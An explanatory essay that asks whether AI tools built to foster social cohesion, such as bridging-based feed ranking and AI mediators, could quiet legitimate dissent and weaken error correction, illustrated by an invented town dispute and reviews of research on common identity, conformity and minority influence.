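# Could AI-engineered social cohesion weaken a society's ability to notice and correct its errors?

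## The question, the terms and the argument in outline

AI-engineered social cohesion is the use of artificial intelligence to build trust and goodwill among people who distrust one another, usually members of opposed political camps. Systems with this aim already operate on social media, in public consultations and in online fact-checking. Their supporters hope to reduce hostility, but some critics fear that people who have just made peace may be slower to point out the group's mistakes.

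An invented case illustrates the worry. A town of 20,000 people is fighting over a plan to replace its river intake with new wells, on cheap land near a closed landfill. One camp wants lower water bills, while the other resents the construction costs and the developers who stand to profit. After meetings end in shouting, the council brings in an AI mediator, a language-model system that collects people's opinions and drafts statements intended to win their shared endorsement. Several hundred residents submit their views and criticize the drafts, and the software revises the text over three rounds until four in five endorse it. The wells will go ahead, with a cap on bills and a levy on developers, and neighbors who had stopped speaking are talking again.

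Three residents who live beside the landfill had a different objection. They suspect that solvents from the landfill have reached the groundwater. Their suspicion got one sentence in the first draft. In the second it became a wish for reassurance about water quality, and it was left out of the last draft, which scored better without it. Nobody forbade them to raise the matter again, but they let it drop because the town is pleased with its agreement and persisting would look like spite.

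### The terms

Social cohesion means trust, goodwill and a sense of belonging among the members of a group or society. The town now has more of it, and that is a real gain. Cohesion does not require shared opinions, since people can trust neighbors whose votes they strongly disapprove of.

What the town may have lost is some of its capacity for error correction, the process by which a group notices a mistake, hears it voiced, takes it seriously and revises its belief or policy. The process has four steps:

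- **Noticing.** The three residents noticed, or thought they did, when the water from their garden wells began to smell.
- **Voicing.** Someone has to state the problem where others can find it.
- **Hearing.** The people with power to act have to treat the claim as possibly true and, here, pay for a laboratory test.
- **Revising.** If the test comes back bad, they have to change the plan.

If any step fails, the mistake goes uncorrected. In the town, the process failed at the voicing step, after the software had already hidden the claim.

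Dissent means openly stating a view that differs from the group's majority or official position. The three residents dissented at first and then stopped. Legitimate disagreement is a sincere claim, objection or grievance that is open to reasons, whether or not it is correct, popular or politely put. The residents' suspicion about solvents qualifies even if the laboratory later finds the water clean, or if one of them had shouted it. A rumor planted by a rival contractor would not qualify. Dissent is not always legitimate disagreement, since a person who dissents openly can be lying, and people can also keep a legitimate disagreement to themselves.

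Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other side. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and subtracting one rating from the other. It is distinct from disagreement over issues, since friends can disagree about the wells for years, and people who want the same wells can still detest each other because they vote differently. In principle, a system could shrink the gap in warmth without resolving any disagreement about water.

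Three kinds of AI system are relevant to the question. Feed-ranking software orders the posts people see on social media. The relevant kind, bridging-based ranking, moves up posts that it predicts will build trust or understanding across divided groups. AI mediators and summarizers condense many people's opinions into a short text, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine did for the 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Approval-based fact-checking publishes a correction to a post only when people with differing viewpoints rate the correction helpful. Community Notes on X and Meta's *Community Notes* both follow this rule.

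### The argument that cohesion weakens correction

The argument has four premises:

1. AI can raise social cohesion at scale.
2. The means it uses also reduce the voicing or the visibility of legitimate disagreement.
3. With less of that disagreement, a society finds and fixes fewer of its errors.
4. Nothing else makes up the loss.

If all four claims are true, engineered cohesion weakens a society's ability to correct its errors.

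Optimists need the premise about scale as much as critics do. Older methods of bringing opponents together work on small groups. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that even well-funded deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens discusses an issue with trained facilitators, reach only a few hundred people, and that citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200. Language models can condense thousands of comments, screen for abuse and prompt people to reflect. Each further participant adds only the cost of computation, which has fallen by roughly a factor of ten a year for a task of equal quality. This low cost also allows flaws to spread, since a bad summarizing rule affects every town that installs the software, rather than the single meeting a clumsy human mediator would spoil.

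Critics and supporters disagree about the means. Software can make a view hard to find by ranking it low or leaving it out of a summary, even while people keep expressing it. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, raised this danger early, in reply to the technologist Aviv Ovadya's proposal for bridging-based ranking. Clyde argued that a platform that pushed the bridging score too far could soften public debate and end by "silencing certain viewpoints altogether", and asked whether climate advocates, for instance, should have to tone down alarming news. Wichers (2026), in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, makes a similar complaint about Polis, a consultation platform used in Taiwan. Polis highlights statements that win support across groups, so the divisive ones fade from attention.

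People can also fall silent on their own. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, observe that when research teams use language models to help interpret data, clean, well-organized output tends to bring quick agreement, which can hide distinctions in the data. None of this work measures lost dissent among citizens. Clyde and Wichers reason from how the systems work, and Wang and Kuang make their observation in support of a design proposal.

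Wichers also objects, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that some political conflicts are between real values, so no discussion will ever show either side to be mistaken. The argument about error correction covers only disputes in which a side can be mistaken. The town can reasonably compromise on who should pay for the wells, which is a conflict of interests and values, but a compromise can't settle whether there are solvents in the groundwater.

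The idea that a society needs disagreement to find its errors is old. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave four reasons for protecting dissent. A silenced opinion may be true, or it may be false but contain part of the truth that the prevailing view lacks. Even when the prevailing view is wholly true, people who never hear it contested hold it as a prejudice, hardly knowing the grounds for it, and in time they lose sight of its meaning. In *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, a lecture that the British Academy published in 1961, Popper proposed that philosophers stop asking which sources of knowledge are best and ask instead how anyone can hope to detect and eliminate error. His answer was to criticize other people's theories and, if possible, one's own. He considered self-criticism desirable but not indispensable, because others may supply the criticism.

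Mill wrote mainly against coercion, by law or by public opinion. A ranking formula doesn't coerce anyone, but some of his reasoning still applies. He argued that arguments have no effect on people until someone presents them, and that a true opinion stays alive only if it "actually is, vigorously and earnestly contested". Freedom to object therefore does little when nobody sees the objection. Popper's division of labor supports the same conclusion, because a council can be poor at doubting itself without much harm as long as others doubt it. Neither philosopher gives a measure of how much disagreement is enough. Much disagreement is repetition, and a town loses nothing by missing the hundredth complaint about water bills. The premise is most plausible for disagreement that carries information other people lack.

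Other safeguards might make up for the loss. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists courts, retrials, elections and correctable records among the devices that keep a society's mistakes reversible. In the town, a regulator that samples every new well would find the solvents whatever the three residents did. But many such devices depend on someone raising the problem. A court can't hear a case without a plaintiff, and an election won't fix a problem that no candidate mentions. Wang and Kuang suggest that the software itself routinely bring up counter-themes and outlying data, so that no team member suffers socially for dissenting. That would help with claims already in the record, but the software could not bring up a smell in three garden wells that nobody had reported.

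### The argument that cohesion improves correction

The opposing argument begins with the town before the mediator arrived. Suppose the three residents did speak at one of the angry meetings. Half the room assumed they belonged to the anti-development camp and had found a new excuse for delay. The council's engineer argued against the camp without addressing their claim, and nobody ordered a test. The town had plenty of dissent, but hostility kept people from listening to it.

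Enríquez and colleagues describe how partisans overestimate their opponents' extremism, which makes them hostile in advance and crowds out real exchange. Like-minded communities also punish members who depart from the local view, so doubters learn to keep quiet. A divided society may therefore be bad at correction because each side ignores criticism from the other and discourages it among its own members. Enríquez and colleagues hold that structured discussion changes disagreement without suppressing it, and they cite studies of deliberative forums in which participants revised their views in response to evidence and recognized legitimate concerns they had never considered.

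Mill also offers support here, observing that abuse of unpopular opinions deters people from professing them and from listening to those who do. He thought that, for the sake of truth, restraining this abuse was far more important than restraining rudeness toward the prevailing view. But he distrusted politeness as a test of fair discussion, because people take offense "whenever the attack is telling and powerful". A civility filter based on the target's reaction would filter out many of the best objections.

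Software can also make it easier to speak up. In a study of AI-facilitated discussion in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), participants found the AI's contributions slightly off the mark and felt free to criticize them because doing so wouldn't insult a colleague. One recalled that "it was easy for everyone to say what they really thought". This is testimony from a few people about one tool, but it contradicts the claim that AI facilitation makes people hold back.

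A supporter can add that reducing hostility is different from reducing disagreement. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* separates constructive conflict, which can be part of important social change, from destructive conflict, in which positions harden around identity and become intractable. The four-premise argument would not apply to software that reduced only destructive conflict. It is less certain that anyone can build such software. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* holds that efforts to stop conflict from spreading often also weaken error detection, and that efforts to maximize detection often let polarization grow.

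Enríquez and colleagues concede part of this. They say the evidence shows that components can work in carefully designed settings, and they warn that language-model summaries underrepresent minority views and that an AI could manufacture a consensus nobody had reached by reasoning. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), which also favors AI in public deliberation, accepts that premature consensus can silence disagreement and describes a system that shows participants' differing experiences instead of reducing them to one outcome. Supporters mostly share the critics' worry about the means but believe good design can address it.

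### How the two arguments fit together

Both arguments can hold for the same town, because one is chiefly about voicing and the other chiefly about hearing. A little arithmetic shows what follows. Let the chance that the town corrects a given mistake be

P = n × v × h × r

where n is the chance that someone notices it, v the chance that the claim then reaches the public, h the chance that those in charge take it seriously, and r the chance that they then change course. If a mediator halves v and doubles h, P stays the same. But h cannot rise above 1. Where a council already takes seven claims in ten seriously, perfect goodwill would multiply h by only about 1.4, and any fall in voicing of more than 30 percent would leave the town worse at correcting itself, other things equal. Where the council listens to one claim in ten, there is far more to gain. The same software could therefore help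 a bitterly divided town and harm a friendly one.

The harm from making people less likely to speak up also depends on how many know about the problem, and is greatest when few do. Suppose each person who knows has a one-half chance of speaking up, independently of the others, and the mediator lowers that to one quarter. If ten people know, the chance that at least one speaks falls only from 99.9 percent to 94 percent. If three know, it falls from 88 percent to 58 percent.

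Real neighbors do not decide independently, and v and h are not independent either. A resident who expects jeers keeps quiet, so lower hostility may raise both v and h. But a resident who has just made peace with the people next door may also keep quiet, to avoid another quarrel. The formula does not show which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between a small group of friends and a nation of strangers.

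## Common identity: what it achieves and whether it quiets justified complaint

One well-studied way to lower hostility is to persuade rivals that they belong to the same larger group, such as a town or a nation. Psychologists call this a common ingroup identity. The two camps in the town, for instance, might come to think of themselves as residents who all drink the same water. This makes people warmer toward former outsiders, though the effect is usually modest and short-lived. Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, who developed the idea, warn in *Included but invisible?* that stressing what groups share may hinder efforts to deal with inequities between them.

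### How two groups become one

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio, two American social psychologists, worked out the common ingroup identity model with colleagues in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Dovidio (2010), in *Social Harmony versus Social Change?*, a lecture, presents it as a chain of causes:

1. People sort one another into "us" and "them", and they like, trust and help their own side more.
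2. Something in the situation blurs the line. The groups may work together on a task, discover that they are alike, or live under norms of equal treatment.
3. People redraw the boundary so that it takes in both groups. The model calls this step recategorization.
4. The favor they keep for insiders now extends to people they used to count as outsiders.
5. Warmer feelings follow, along with weaker stereotypes and more willingness to help.

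People who adopt a common identity count more people as part of their group but remain just as partial to it, so the enlarged group still has outsiders. Dovidio, Saguy and Shnabel (2009), in *Cooperation and Conflict within Groups*, give German reunification as an example. Emphasizing a shared German identity improved relations between East and West Germans, but it was also associated with more bias against people from other European countries.

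Recategorization as one group is only one possibility. Frisch, Sebben and colleagues (2022), in *Support for Social Change Among Members of Advantaged Groups*, use the example of Swiss nationals and immigrants in Switzerland, who might see themselves in any of four ways:

- as two separate groups
- as one group, the people of Switzerland
- as two groups within one larger group, which psychologists call a dual identity
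- as separate individuals who belong to no group that matters

Gaertner, Mann, Murrell and Dovidio (1989) compared three of these in a laboratory experiment, *Reducing Intergroup Bias*. Students worked on a problem in groups of three. The experimenters then brought pairs of groups together and used seating, names and other cues to make the six students feel like two groups, one group or six individuals. Students who felt like one group or like individuals showed less bias than those who felt like two groups. Those who felt like one group were less biased mainly because they liked the former outsiders more, as the fourth step of the model predicts, while those who felt like individuals were less biased mainly because they liked the former insiders less.

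Gaertner and Dovidio also draw on a 1954 study in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma, split them into two groups and had the groups compete for prizes. The boys were soon trading insults and raiding each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not calm them. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, including a failed water supply and a stalled truck, and after several of these the hostility faded. Sherif credited the shared goals. Gaertner and Dovidio add that working toward such goals changes how people draw the boundary between groups.

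An earlier camp of Sherif's turned out differently. Gina Perry recounts in *The Lost Boys* (2018) that the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. When the staff secretly damaged the boys' belongings to start a feud, some worked out that the adults had done it. Boys who trusted each other had less reason to blame the other group. This is one anecdote about a few children, but it supports the view that goodwill can help people find a mistake.

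### How much warmer, and for how long

Levendusky (2018), in *Americans, Not Partisans*, applied the model to American political parties. Participants who read and wrote about their national identity afterward felt warmer toward the opposing party than participants who had not. In surveys from 2008, Levendusky also found less hostility among people interviewed close to the July 4 holiday. Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels (2020), in *No Additional Evidence that Proximity to the July 4th Holiday Affects Affective Polarization*, tested for the holiday effect again and found no further evidence of it. Their result does not undermine Levendusky's experiment, but it weakens the claim that ordinary patriotic occasions bring partisans together without anyone directing their attention to what they share.

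In a later, much larger test, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned some 32,000 Americans to short interventions proposed by academics and practitioners. Many reduced partisan animosity, and the most effective either showed likable people with different politics or stressed identities that rival partisans share. But other treatments, such as correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what their opponents think, were the most effective at reducing support for undemocratic practices. So an appeal to common identity may reduce animosity without correcting people's mistaken beliefs.

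Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization Is Hard*, pooled 77 treatments from 25 studies. On average, a treatment improved feelings toward the other party by about 5.4 points on a 100-point warmth scale, and the gain faded within two weeks. Holliday and colleagues also tried giving people several treatments at once and repeating treatments over time, but neither made the gain much larger or more lasting.

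Longer contact might do better than a short message. Dovidio describes a study of White and Black fourth-graders in Portugal in which recategorization made the children warmer toward classmates from the other group who were present. The warmth extended to the other group as a whole and was still detectable three weeks later. Results from a national program were weaker. Reimer, Love and colleagues (2021), in *Building Social Cohesion Through Intergroup Contact*, evaluated the National Citizen Service, which mixes teenagers in England and Northern Ireland in small teams for three to four weeks and reached almost 100,000 of them in 2018. The 2,099 participants in the study became slightly less anxious about members of other ethnic groups and slightly better at seeing their point of view, but Reimer and colleagues found no evidence that liking or trust had changed by the end of the program. Another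 evaluation, which compared participants with similar teenagers outside the program, found slightly warmer attitudes four to six months later.

An intervention that raises people's warmth by five points for two weeks will not repair a divided society, and any silence that depends on that warmth should end when the warmth fades. The timing may still matter, because a town that votes on its wells during those two weeks will have the wells for decades.

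### What a weaker group stops noticing

The boys at Robbers Cave were equals. *Beyond prejudice* (Dixon, Levine and colleagues, 2012) describes a thought experiment by the sociologist Mary Jackman in which the camp goes on for years, one group gains lasting control of its resources, and that group's comfort depends on a steady flow of benefits from the other. Jackman argues that the dominant boys would then have every reason to be pleasant, because open hostility would put the arrangement at risk, while affection would make the arrangement harder for the other boys to recognize and resist. Friendly relations in such a camp would not show that anyone had fixed the underlying problem.

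People's preferences fit this account. Dovidio reports how strongly White and Black respondents in a 2003 study favored each way of seeing relations between their groups, with higher numbers showing a stronger preference:

| Way of seeing the two groups | White respondents | Black respondents |
|---|---|---|
| One common group | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Two groups within one (dual identity) | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Separate individuals | 5.6 | 4.0 |
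| Two separate groups | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Dovidio, Gaertner and Saguy (2009), in *Commonality and the complexity of "we"*, link this difference to majorities' desire to preserve a system that benefits them and minorities' desire to raise their standing. Dovidio, Saguy and Shnabel describe a laboratory study in which members of a group that controlled research credits preferred talking about what the groups had in common to talking about their difference in power, while members of the other group wanted to talk about both equally. A comparison of two groups of Israeli Jews, the higher-status Ashkenazim and the lower-status Mizrahim, gave similar results. Commonality is therefore the easier topic for both sides to accept, and a mediator, human or artificial, that looked for topics everyone welcomed would tend to leave out the difference in power.

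Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Harmony*, tested how such a conversation affects the weaker side. They divided students into groups of three and brought the groups together in pairs. One group in each pair had the power to decide, at the end, how to divide ten course credits between the two groups. The groups talked first, and the experimenters told some pairs to focus on what they had in common and others on their differences.

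Weaker groups that had talked about commonalities liked the stronger group more and paid less attention to the inequality between them. They also expected a fairer division of the credits, but the stronger groups favored themselves regardless of what the groups had discussed, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Irony of Harmony*, a summary for general readers.

Dovidio's lecture gives the coefficients of the statistical model behind this result. Talking about commonalities instead of differences raised the weaker group's expectation of generosity by 0.67 units. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives the share that went with each change of mind:

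- through liking the stronger group: 0.76 × 0.67 ≈ 0.51
- through paying less attention to the inequality: (−0.87) × (−0.21) ≈ 0.18

On these figures, nearly three-quarters of the misplaced confidence was associated with liking and about a quarter with inattention. This split is only suggestive, because the experimenters varied the conversation but not liking or attention separately. Still, liking seems to account for most of the misplaced confidence, so it may be hard to avoid that confidence while keeping the liking.

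The credits experiment comes closer to error correction than most research on common identity, because the weaker groups made a prediction that turned out to be false. It shows that they failed to notice a problem, but not whether they would have kept quiet once they saw the credits. In a real town, people usually find out how an agreement has affected them, but they may find out too late if they gave up a safeguard because they expected fair treatment.

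Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer toward Arabs, and people who saw Jews as fairer were less supportive of social change. Dovidio used a similar model to predict willingness to take collective action among Muslims surveyed in India. Surveys like these can't establish what causes what, because an Arab citizen who already considers Jews fair may find it easier to make Jewish friends.

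### From noticing to acting

Other experiments changed people's sense of identity without a conversation. *Understanding how common ingroup identity undermines collective action among disadvantaged-group members* (Ufkes, Calcagno and colleagues, 2016) reports two with Black and Latino Americans. Some participants were reminded of their common identity as Americans, and others of their separate ethnic or racial identity. Those reminded of the common identity were less willing to act to improve their group's position, such as by protesting or signing a petition. They also felt less anger on the group's behalf and had less faith that it could achieve anything. In the second experiment, they were also less likely to recognize inequality between groups. Part of the difference may be because the reminder of ethnic identity made the other participants more willing to act.

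Ufkes, Dovidio and Tel (2015), in *Identity and collective action among European Kurds*, found that Kurds with a stronger Kurdish identity were more willing to take collective action, while those with a stronger European identity were less willing, apparently because they were less angry. The link with European identity appeared mainly when the researchers drew attention to structural disadvantage, and was largely absent when they drew attention to a specific incident. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a shared identity would do little to stop a resident from reporting a bad smell in a garden well, but would be more likely to keep residents from asking why the town always puts its landfills next to the same streets.

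Willingness to protest is only a proxy for error correction. Protesters can be mistaken about the facts, and a group may calm down because its situation has improved. Most of these studies also record what people say they would do, which is easier than doing it. Even a justified protest corrects nothing unless the people in power respond. The findings are still relevant to the noticing and voicing steps, because people who no longer see an injustice, or no longer feel angry about it, are less likely to report it. But the connection is loose. *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) reports an average correlation of .31 between perceiving injustice and taking or intending collective action, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

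### A small effect with a rival explanation

Reimer and Sengupta mainly wanted to check how well the quieting effect holds up across the whole literature, so they combined 98 studies of 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups, including caste, ethnic and sexual minorities. All the studies examined intergroup contact, meaning encounters and friendships with members of an advantaged group. Contact is one of the usual ways to build a common identity, though the two are not the same.

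On average, people with more contact perceived slightly less injustice, took slightly less collective action and gave slightly less support to policies meant to help their group. The last two columns of the table come from the smaller set of studies that measured both pleasant and unpleasant contact. They show how each kind relates to the outcome when the other is held constant.

| Outcome | Average correlation with contact | Studies expected to find the opposite | Pleasant contact, adjusted | Unpleasant contact, adjusted |
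|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived injustice | −.07 | 31% | −.05 | .14 |
| Collective action | −.06 | 36% | .00 | .11 |
| Support for helpful policies | −.07 | 25% | .03 | .04 |

A correlation of −.07 is very small. Differences in contact account for about half of one percent of the differences in perceived injustice. Contact is more strongly correlated with prejudice, at −.18 among minorities and −.23 among majorities in an earlier meta-analysis that Reimer and Sengupta cite. The link with perceived injustice strengthened to −.13 in studies of adults that asked directly about pleasant contact, which is the kind the critics had in mind. But 126 of the 140 samples came from surveys taken at a single moment, so the link may exist because people who care about injustice avoid making friends in the advantaged group. Tests for publication bias were inconclusive.

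The results adjusted for unpleasant contact suggest another explanation. People who have many pleasant encounters with an advantaged group tend to have fewer unpleasant ones, and unpleasant encounters make discrimination visible. These people might therefore complain less because they have been treated badly less often, rather than because pleasant contact has quieted them. Reimer and Sengupta conclude that pleasant contact was no longer linked to any of the outcomes after this adjustment.

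The figures support the rival explanation for collective action and policy support, but the case is weaker for perceived injustice. Pleasant and unpleasant contact correlated at −.16, so the part of the original −.07 link that runs through unpleasant contact should be about −.16 × .14, or −.02. The adjusted estimate of −.05 is consistent with this, though its plausible range of −.11 to .01 just includes zero. The arithmetic is rough because the averages come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that the rival explanation accounts for only part of the effect on noticing injustice.

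If this explanation is right and people learn that something is wrong through unpleasant encounters, cohesion software that hides those encounters could quiet complaint without making anyone friendlier. A feed that hides insults from a minority's members spares them real harm, but it may also hide evidence of how others treat them. Reimer and Sengupta make the related point that planned programs could reduce disadvantaged people's awareness of injustice because such programs aim to produce pleasant contact.

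Reimer and colleagues found no change in how disadvantaged Asian and Black participants in the National Citizen Service felt relative to White people. But the program also had no detectable effect on liking, so it is a poor test of whether liking makes people feel less disadvantaged.

Research on national identity is similarly mixed. Bu (2026), in *Superordinate Identities and Minority Solidarity*, surveyed 988 Asian Americans three times between November 2020 and January 2021, and analyzed a survey that questioned 658 Black and 272 Latino Americans three times around the 2020 election. Asian and Latino participants who identified more strongly as American were generally less supportive of policies associated with minorities, such as affirmative action or more open immigration, with correlations between −.12 and −.39. Among Black participants, only one of the three correlations was clearly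 negative. Participants who identified more strongly as people of color, a group that excludes White Americans, tended to be more supportive on nearly every issue.

Those figures compare different people. They don't show what happens when the same person comes to feel more American, which is the change that building a common identity would involve. Bu found no reliable change in policy views after such shifts, but the surveys were only weeks apart and people's identities barely changed in that time, so the evidence is limited. Policy support is also a questionable sign of error correction. A person who opposes affirmative action may have overlooked an injustice, or may have considered it and reached a different view about the remedy.

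### Keeping both identities, and the effect on the stronger group

Much of the harm may come from asking people to drop their old identity. When Ufkes and colleagues reminded Black and Latino participants of their ethnic and American identities together, the participants' willingness to act did not fall. The researchers concluded that the harm came from focusing exclusively on the common identity. Based on the credits experiment, Saguy and colleagues had similarly recommended encounters that address both common ties and unjust inequalities. Results from the National Citizen Service are also somewhat encouraging, since its small benefits were larger for teenagers who had talked more about group differences.

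The protection may be incomplete. Bu points to older research suggesting that a strong attachment to the larger group can pacify people even when they are also strongly attached to their own. In Dovidio's figures, White respondents rated the single common group above the dual identity, while Black respondents rated the single group far lower than White respondents did. A designer who follows the majority's preference will therefore tend to choose the version more likely to quiet the minority.

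The stronger group's response also matters, because its members usually decide whether anyone acts on a complaint. *Friendship Diversity and Adolescents' Civic Action and Commitment to Social Change*, reviewing earlier research, reports that friendships with disadvantaged people can increase majority members' support for social change. Frisch and colleagues analyzed surveys of 2,304 members of advantaged ethnic and religious groups in 12 countries, asking about past actions as well as intentions. People who felt accepted by minority members, and not seen as prejudiced or immoral, were more likely to have supported equality. So were people with a dual identity, who saw the groups as two parts of a larger whole. Each link held independently of the other, and feeling accepted was no more strongly linked to support among people with a dual identity. The surveys can't rule out that people earn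 acceptance by working for equality.

Frisch and colleagues attribute the link with acceptance to what each side wants from an encounter. Members of an advantaged group want others to see them as decent people, and resist complaints that seem to condemn them. Members of a disadvantaged group want power and respect. In the town, the council's engineer might order a water test more readily if the residents beside the landfill did not seem to be accusing the whole council of corruption. The residents need some sign that the council considers them competent judges of what they smelled.

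What advantaged people say may matter as much as how friendly they are. Reimer and Sengupta cite experiments in which pleasant contact made disadvantaged people more willing to act if the advantaged person they met called the inequality illegitimate or supported changing it. In other research they describe, contact was associated with more support for change when disadvantaged people felt that the advantaged group listened to them and considered them intelligent. The credits experiment had none of these conditions, because its friendlier conversations steered people away from the inequality. Reimer and Sengupta do not weigh possible gains among the advantaged against losses among the disadvantaged, and they leave open whether contact helps or hinders social change overall.

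## Dissent and minority influence: how disagreement helps a group find its errors

The three residents beside the landfill could help their town in several ways by speaking up. If they are right about the solvents, the town can put its wells somewhere else. Even if they are wrong, their objection may encourage a neighbor to mention a different doubt, perhaps about the cost of the pipes. And a council that has to answer them may study the plan more closely and find a fault nobody had suspected. Psychologists have tested each of these benefits, mostly on students and mostly with tasks that have a known right answer, so they can tell when a group has made a mistake.

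### Freeing others to say what they see

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a series of experiments in which seven to nine young men looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines matched it. All but one worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student answered near the end, after hearing most of the others. People doing this task alone make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but the 123 students who faced a unanimous group gave the wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the wrong answer.

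In interviews afterward, some of those who yielded said they had decided that the group must be right. Many others had suspected that the group was just copying its first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but they went along without voicing their doubts.

Asch then gave the student an ally who answered truthfully. Errors fell from about 37 percent of answers to about 9 percent. To test whether the ally had to be right, Asch had the majority choose a moderately wrong line while one dissenter chose an even worse one. Errors still fell to 9 percent. A dissenter whose answer was wrong, but less wrong than the majority's, cut errors by only about a third. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Conformity* reports that in a later experiment, even a dissenter who wore thick glasses and complained of not seeing the lines well reduced conformity.

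How an ally left also mattered. When the ally joined the majority after six trials, the student's errors rose to about the level seen without an ally. When the ally instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. If this holds outside the laboratory, the landfill residents would do more harm to other doubters by publicly endorsing the agreement than by staying away from the vote.

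Later studies have found the same kind of conformity beyond American students of the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line task with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent, which fell to 25 percent when participants earned money for correct answers. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, 38 percent of answers conformed to the group's. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 percent. Results vary with the task, and a small study they review found that payment increased conformity when the task was difficult, perhaps because people who badly want to be right rely on others when they can't judge for themselves. According to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more to a majority from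 their own group than to a majority of outsiders.

Franzen and Mader tested the pressure of a unanimous group but not how much an ally relieves it. An ally can also help only people who have something to say. Asch's students could all see the lines, whereas most people in the town have never smelled the garden wells. An ally would help the few who have noticed something and wonder whether they are imagining it, so hiding one objection could keep several of them from speaking up.

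### How a minority changes minds

A dissenter who is right still has to persuade people who outnumber him. The French psychologist Serge Moscovici thought minorities do this by holding consistently to their position. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) put two confederates among four ordinary participants and asked all six to name the color of 36 slides, all of them different shades of blue. When the confederates called every slide green, the others said "green" 8.42 percent of the time. The figure was 1.25 percent when the confederates said "green" 24 times and "blue" 12 times, and 0.25 percent in groups without confederates.

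Few people gave in openly, but a later test suggested that more had changed in private. Participants sat alone and judged colors that shifted gradually from blue to green, and those who had heard the consistent pair started seeing green sooner. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up in which a consistent majority drew 40 percent "green" answers and a consistent minority only 10 percent, yet only the minority changed how people judged colors afterward. Moscovici concluded that people go along with a majority without believing it, while a consistent minority makes them examine the matter for themselves, a process he called conversion.

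The slides in these experiments were blue, so the minority was spreading an error. Persistence can help a crank persuade others as much as it helps a resident whose water is contaminated.

Moscovici's more ambitious evidence has not held up. Someone who stares at a blue slide and then at a white screen sees a yellow-orange afterimage, while a green slide leaves a reddish-purple one. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported that when a minority called blue slides green, other people's afterimages shifted toward reddish purple, as if the minority had changed what they saw. Butera and colleagues describe several attempts to repeat this. In one, majorities produced the same shift, and in another, it appeared only among participants who suspected a trick. A third researcher noticed that the original slide contained a lot of green light. With a purer blue, the shift went the other way, which suggests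 that participants had looked harder at the slide after hearing an odd answer.

This more modest explanation still supports the case for dissent, because people who look again are more likely to catch a mistake. But it removes the reason for thinking that only a minority can make them look again.

Other research partly supports Moscovici. Butera and colleagues summarize a 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and colleagues, which found that minorities generally have more influence on private or indirect measures of opinion than on what people say openly. This pattern was stronger when the minority was a recognizable social group, typically a deviant one, than when it was just a small number of people. But the meta-analysis did not support Moscovici's claim that majorities change only public answers. In other experiments, people thought harder about a majority's argument than a minority's, especially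 when the argument threatened their own interests. A townsperson facing higher water bills might therefore study the majority's reasons carefully.

Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, doubted that minorities need a theory of their own. In their model, the influence of a group of N people is

I = s × N^t

where s is the influence of one person and t is less than 1, so each additional person adds less than the one before. In one study of high-school students judging lines, t was about one half. At that value, nine people exert three times the influence of one person, not nine times. A lone dissenter would then have a fair amount of influence without any special power to make people think. Later research has found that a straight line usually fits the data about as well as this curve, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

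Group identity also affects whether people listen to a minority. In two studies that Butera and colleagues describe, people privately shifted toward the views of a dissenting minority from their own group but rejected the same kind of message from outsiders. This supports the optimists' case, since a town whose camps see themselves as one community may be more willing to consider a complaint from either camp. But other studies have found that outsiders can change private opinions just as much, or more.

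Dissent is also more likely to influence listeners who can't easily explain it away. In a variant of Asch's task, a minority had some private influence until the experimenters told participants that the lines involved optical illusions. After that it had none, presumably because participants assumed that the minority had fallen for the illusion. Neighbors who believe that worried people imagine smells have a similar excuse for not ordering a water test.

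### Thinking more widely, even when the dissenter is wrong

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued that a dissenting minority makes people think about the whole problem, whereas Moscovici thought it makes them think about the minority's own position. In Nemeth's account, as Butera and colleagues summarize it, people who find a majority against them are under stress and assume it is probably right, so they concentrate on its answer. A minority is less threatening, and people assume it is probably wrong, but its persistence unsettles them enough to consider other possibilities. Nemeth called the narrower thinking convergent and the wider thinking divergent.

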